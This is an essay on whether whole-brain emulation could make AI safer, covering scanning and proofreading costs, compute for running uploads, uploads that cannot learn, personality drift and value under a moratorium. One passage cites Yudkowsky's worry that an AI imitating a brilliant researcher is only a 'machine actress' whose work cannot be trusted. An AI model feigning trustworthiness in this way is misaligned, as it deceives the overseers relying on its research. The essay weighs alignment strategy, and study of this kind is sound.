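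By the memo's estimate, seven of the improved microscopes, costing less than $2 million in total, could scan a mouse brain in a year. Yet Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, budgets about $100 million and five years for mapping a mouse brain. This suggests that microscopes will be a small part of the total cost once they are fast enough. For a human brain, preparing the tissue alone would occupy 1,000 to 2,000 people for a year in the memo's scenario, which divides the brain into 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Nobody has tried expansion at close to this scale, and it is unclear whether the blocks would all swell evenly enough to fit back together.

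The neurons also have to be traced through the images, and people have to proofread the tracings. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and that the proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. Schons expects the total to be far lower now because of expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's cell barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google system that checks automatic tracings. PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality electron-microscope images.

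Even that may not be enough for a human brain. Experts correcting a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. Working 84 times faster would still take about 3.6 billion hours and cost $36 billion at $10 an hour, far more than the cheapest microscope fleet in the table. This estimate is probably too high, since most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many of them should be easier to trace than cortical neurons. Still, Dalrymple's remark that the microscopes are the expensive part is true only if software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

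### Which steps AI would speed up

Dalrymple expected AI to take over the work in roughly this order:

1. Turning images into wiring maps, which deep learning had already begun to speed up substantially in 2017.
2. Working out how a nervous system behaves from its map.
3. Choosing where to aim the microscope's beams and lenses, to get more information from less light.
4. Designing microscopes and the machines that slice and prepare tissue.
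5. Planning the manufacture of the microscopes at the lowest cost, and managing breakdowns and repairs.

He thought the last step would require something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots by itself. PATHFINDER fits the top of his list well.

Automating the easy steps helps only up to a point. If laboratory work takes half the project's time, AI that does everything else instantly makes the project only twice as fast. The participants expected that building equipment, running experiments and working out what a failed model is missing would remain slow. One of them noted that AI could still help with the last of these. A team that can test only a few ideas a week about what is missing might test several a day if AI handled the steps in between.

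### The first billion dollars

Most of Dalrymple's list for a first $1 billion is meant to reduce this uncertainty. It starts with the two kinds of barcoding and a dedicated synchrotron beamline, where researchers would look for ways to stabilise tissue, see how many labels X-rays can distinguish, and check claims that imaging could become 10 to 100 times faster. Together these projects would show which of his two budgets was realistic. Taiwan already has a beamline devoted entirely to connectomics, so the beamline work need not start from scratch.

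The project to design robotic assembly lines for microscopes would matter much less if X-rays turned out good enough. At first, davidad would buy a few light-sheet microscopes, one to film living organoids and the others to image expanded tissue. His two long shots were neural dust and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce.

### When an upload could exist

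Dalrymple's "before 2040" assumed unlimited funding. His slow route takes ten years to scan the brain, so all 600,000 microscopes would have to be running by 2030 to finish by 2040. With 16,000 of the hypothetical faster microscopes, a single-pass scan would take one year and could start as late as 2039. Most of the time before then would go to learning what to measure and testing the method on smaller brains. A mistake discovered after the human scan would be very serious, because the scan destroys the brain.

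Schons gives a later date. If emulation first succeeds in an animal with fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, while the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this dramatically, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemical reactions.

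Schons's forecast doesn't directly contradict Dalrymple's because Schons, unlike Dalrymple, wasn't assuming unlimited money. He may also have been forecasting something easier. The 2026 memo interprets his forecast as describing a generic human brain that can't learn, which wouldn't be an upload of any particular person.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, so on this view the first upload would come after AGI. Neurons grown for experiments need 1 to 3 months to mature, even with a superintelligence in charge. The author allows 3 to 12 months for learning how neurons behave and change, 2 to 4 for testing the method on a mouse, and 2 to 4 for the human scan. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total, provided people have built the equipment and nothing serious goes wrong.

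The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring the first upload forward by only about a week. This is because the slowest step is learning how neurons change over time, and the author doubts that anyone can make much progress on it without near-AGI help. The estimate is a rough guess and assumes that AGI arrives first. If governments halted AI development for decades, or progress stalled, the same money could matter much more.

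## Whether uploads would make AI safer

### Running costs

Jacobjacob's case for uploading assumes that a scanned mind could run faster than a living one. In the comments on the dialogue, jbash complained that everyone took this for granted and gave a rough estimate.

The estimate starts from GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, which jbash guessed ran on four A100 chips costing about $100,000 in total. He or she wrote that a brain has 1,000 times as many synapses as GPT-4 has weights, the numbers that set the strength of the model's connections. jbash then multiplied this ratio by 2 for the different kinds of synapses, 5 for continuous learning, 2 for the complexity of each synapse, 10 for slow communication between chips, and 1.5 for a simulated body and surroundings. One upload would therefore need as much hardware as 300,000 copies of GPT-4, or 1.2 million chips costing $30 billion.

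Another commenter objected that the ratio of synapses to weights was more like 100–200, and jbash admitted being off by a factor of ten. That lowers the estimate to 120,000 chips and $3 billion. jbash thought specially designed chips might save another factor of ten.

The sceptical 2026 memo starts from the brain instead. Its author takes a model with 170 trillion synapses and updates each one 10,000 times per simulated second, at a cost of about 80,000 calculations per synapse per second:

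170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second

This would take about 200,000 H100s, the successor to the A100 AI chip. But most of the computation is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it does far less arithmetic, so memory becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 million gigabytes and each H100 holds 80, so one upload needs roughly 40,000 chips.

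The memo gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000, with 20,000 as the central figure. The lower numbers depend on deleting many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tried in a brain simulation this detailed. Some of a person's memories may be in those synapses, so 40,000 seems the safer number.

Speed has a separate limit, because the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds per step. That rules out ten times human speed, which allows only 10 microseconds per step. Five times human speed allows 20, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. Even that speed is optimistic, since a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simpler neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about 1/120 of real time, 600 times slower than the upload would need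 to run.

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An hour of the upload's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed. An hour of a senior professional's time costs about $200. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

Comparing the cost with a professional's pay is a little unfair, because the point of uploading people was to speed up long trains of thought, which hiring more people can't do. Running a hundred uploads for a year at five times human speed would cost $35 billion and occupy two million chips, about 5% of the 40 million that the memo's author expects to exist by the end of 2026. A rich government could pay for that, but it would get only five years of thinking from each of a hundred people, which would disappoint anyone hoping for centuries of research before AGI arrives.

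### An upload that cannot learn

Dalrymple expected his uploads to form no new memories. He compared them to H.M., an American who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards H.M. could hold a conversation and remembered much of his earlier life, but he forgot new people within minutes of meeting them.

The scan would cause this problem because it destroys the tissue and so records each synapse only once. It may show how strong a synapse is, but not the rule by which that strength changes. To find the rule, researchers would have to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and image them, getting one measurement from each. Nobody knows how many measurements this would take, but by the memo's estimate, a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

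An upload with completely frozen synapses might be worse off than H.M., who could still learn new movements. The memo's author expects the upload's behaviour to remain plausible for only seconds or minutes.

Byrnes thought such a mind would not be useful. He wrote that people can answer questions about an upside-down purple tree without ever having imagined one, by combining things they already know, but that GPT-4 could do this too, and it already existed and was safe. Unlike GPT-4, he argued, people could work something out over hours or weeks, which involves lasting changes to synapses.

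Another commenter imagined uploading a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as they walked into the exam. GPT-4 couldn't solve the problems, but the commenter suspected that the frozen student could. Byrnes had no strong opinion about the exam itself, but he thought the student had done most of the figuring out during the months of practice beforehand. He imagined an upload of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't grow intellectually. It would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but it couldn't write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten does.

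Dalrymple's answer relied on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into short tasks that separate workers can do without knowing the whole. A team would start a fresh copy of the upload, give it a question and some notes, let it work for a few minutes, save what it wrote and start another copy. If each session lasted 15 minutes, five years of full-time work would take about 40,000 sessions, and a copy that spent five minutes reading the notes would lose a third of its time. Expertise is a bigger difficulty, because a researcher who has spent a month on a problem notices things that are hard to put in notes, and each copy would work for only one session. Dalrymple said he was very uncertain whether the hypothesis was true. He also reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered an upload that could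 not learn useless for reducing the risk from AI.

The olympiad example is now out of date. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

So nobody needs a frozen upload to pass a mathematics exam, but these results also count somewhat against Byrnes's reply. Language models don't normally change their weights while they work on a problem, so they are in roughly H.M.'s position, yet they can evidently still produce original mathematics, partly because they can keep a very long text in view. An upload would have to read its notes as a person does and could hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so it would probably gain less from the same method.

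### Would the copy stay human?

The plan's supporters trust an upload because its structure comes from a person. One participant in the dialogue said that human minds usually go wrong in familiar human ways. The worry was that the project might produce "humanish" minds, which behave like people but work differently inside. Citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, this participant guessed that the simplest way to fake being something is often to be it, and expected experiments to settle the matter by checking whether the upload's responses have the same causes as those in living tissue.

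That guess is more convincing for a copied brain than for a network trained to act like one. Jacob Cannell has proposed training an upload on data about a person's behaviour, which would avoid the scan. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a related plan, to align an AI by training it to imitate a human. It identifies the biggest obstacle as ensuring that the model never has to predict the world outside that human. For example, if the person reads the news before writing each day, a model that sees only the writing has to guess the news, so its training rewards it for modelling world events as well as the person. It might become very capable in ways that have little to do with being that person.

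In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky called an AI that plays a brilliant researcher a "machine actress". He argued that if it is hard to get trustworthy work out of such an AI, a plan to have AIs do alignment research fails at the first step. A faithful brain copy would avoid this objection because it wouldn't be acting.

But a slightly inaccurate copy might not behave like the original person. The memo's author points out that small chemical changes can alter a personality. Some antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives such as Valium impair memory, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. But people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The author infers that an upload with slightly wrong rules for learning would probably stay coherent but gradually become less like the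 original person, much as someone might change after years on a drug. At worst, the upload could be "effectively drunk or insane".

This seems to me the most serious objection to trusting an early upload, because the drift could be hard to notice. Its makers would notice if the upload babbled, but they might miss a slight increase in recklessness if it kept producing good work. They couldn't compare it with the living person either, because the scan would have been fatal.

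The author also argues that people can understand the inner workings of AI models better than those of an upload. Engineers could record every spike in an upload, but they would lack the tools to interpret the data, and the original plan was to copy the brain without understanding it. People do have thousands of years of experience in judging one another's character, but this helps only if the upload is still human enough for that experience to apply.

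Safety also depends on who is uploaded. jbash expected few volunteers for a fatal scan and suspected that any who came forward would be unusual, perhaps dangerous fanatics. Others replied that people have long accepted terrible odds for a cause, and that someone dying of cancer would have little to lose. jbash answered that the volunteers must also be good at alignment research, which leaves a very small group.

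### Would faster researchers find the right answer?

One commenter on the dialogue didn't think faster researchers would be enough to solve alignment, but expected uploading to make it possible to upgrade them too. Another replied that ordinary researchers could probably solve it in a hundred years, if a solution exists. The first commenter guessed that they would instead pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

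Readers asked whether this would still hold for only the most safety-minded tenth of researchers, or for many copies of Yudkowsky. They also asked why anyone would have to build the AGI when the hundred years were up. These are good questions, since a team that knows it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can decline to build anything. But declining only helps if everyone else waits too, and at five times human speed, a hundred years of thought would take twenty calendar years.

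Yudkowsky's position is similar to the first commenter's. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as no longer believing that civilisation would reach alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work, unless it first augmented human intelligence. Uploading therefore appeals to him mainly as a way to make people smarter.

Upgrading an upload, however, removes much of the reason to trust it. If a sedative can change someone's judgement, an operation that makes them much cleverer could change it more, and nobody has seen how such a person behaves. Competition makes this worse because it rewards upgrading. A commenter in *A world of competing human emulations* imagines an organisation that uses only faithful uploads falling behind a rival that builds less human minds, with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven.

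jbash had a more basic doubt. Humanity already has a safety strategy that would certainly work, which is not to build strong AGI, and jbash was sure that not everyone would follow it. Why would everyone follow whatever the uploads recommended? One possible answer is that a method for building safe AI would ask much less of companies than a ban does. If the method were slow or expensive, though, some would still be tempted to skip it.

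### Could the research speed up AI instead?

Byrnes and the LessWrong article that calls emulation research net harmful share a fear that AI developers would use what the research discovers about the brain long before anyone completed an upload. The memo's author tried to put a number on this:

time saved on the way to AGI ≈ neuroscience's share of AI progress × the project's share of relevant neuroscience × 1 year

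The author guesses that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress, because most recent advances in AI owe little to the brain. A $100 million project would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The author's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

An average like this could miss the real danger, that a single discovery about how the brain learns might open up a new kind of AI. The author also considers that case, assuming a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years. This raises neuroscience's share to 10% and the project's effect to about two and a half days. But the calculation assumes that money spent on emulation is no more likely to lead to such a discovery than money spent on other neuroscience. Byrnes would probably disagree, since a useful upload requires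 working out the brain's learning rules. If emulation research were ten times as likely to lead to the discovery, the project's effect would be nearly a month.

The fear that brain maps would speed up AI was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Jacobjacob already suspected that forecasts of AGI arriving soon had made it moot, and AI has since advanced very quickly with little help from brain maps.

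### Uploads under a moratorium

If companies keep improving AI, uploads will probably arrive after AI systems that think better and cost far less. The memo's author therefore thinks uploads would be useful mainly if governments agree to stop AI development and the agreement lasts long enough for someone to finish an upload.

Even there, earlier spending helps only if it gets the upload finished before the agreement collapses. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, an upload takes T months to build, and the spending saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is roughly

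Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This probability is greatest when h = 1/T, that is, when the moratorium lasts on average as long as the upload takes. If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3, the value expected from spending $100 million, the probability is 0.9%. The author lowers it to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. The author also estimates a 10% chance that uploads are useful at all and a 10% chance that a moratorium happens if they are, and guesses that having uploads in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

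With eight billion people alive, that reduction in risk would save about 24,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each. The author nevertheless calls the investment probably not cost-effective, presumably because other ways of reducing the risk look better. Every input is a guess, and assuming a 50% chance that uploads would be useful makes the expected number of lives saved five times as high.

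The memo attracted little discussion, and one reader who responded agreed that emulation was a bad investment. Two years earlier, in the comments on MIRI's update, Will Aldred had made the case for starting early. He argued that if a pause in AI is likely to be short or fragile, it is worth training uploading researchers now so that they can make full use of it. He ranked a moratorium above uploads, and uploads above AI built by machine learning, but thought that people could work on a moratorium and uploads together.

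Another commenter agreed with the ranking but thought uploads would gain only a few years. The commenter wrote that even the nicest human, if made superintelligent and run for millions of subjective years, could accidentally destroy everyone. At the memo's speeds, a million subjective years would take 200,000 real years, so the warning applies to uploads much faster than anyone could run at first. Aldred's side suggested copying many people and upgrading them slowly together, so that none became far more powerful than the rest.

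### What Dalrymple came to think

Dalrymple wrote in the 2023 comments that he didn't think uploading would save the world, even if factored cognition worked and someone could simulate all the real mechanisms of learning. This was partly why he was no longer pursuing it.

Davidad had gone to ARIA to work on AI directly. In 2024, his LessWrong profile described him as a programme director there focusing on "safe transformative AI", and listed among his posts a design for such a system and an old essay on why he left AI to upload worms. By 2026 he put the chance of AI doom below 5%, which leaves much less risk for an emergency uploading project to reduce.
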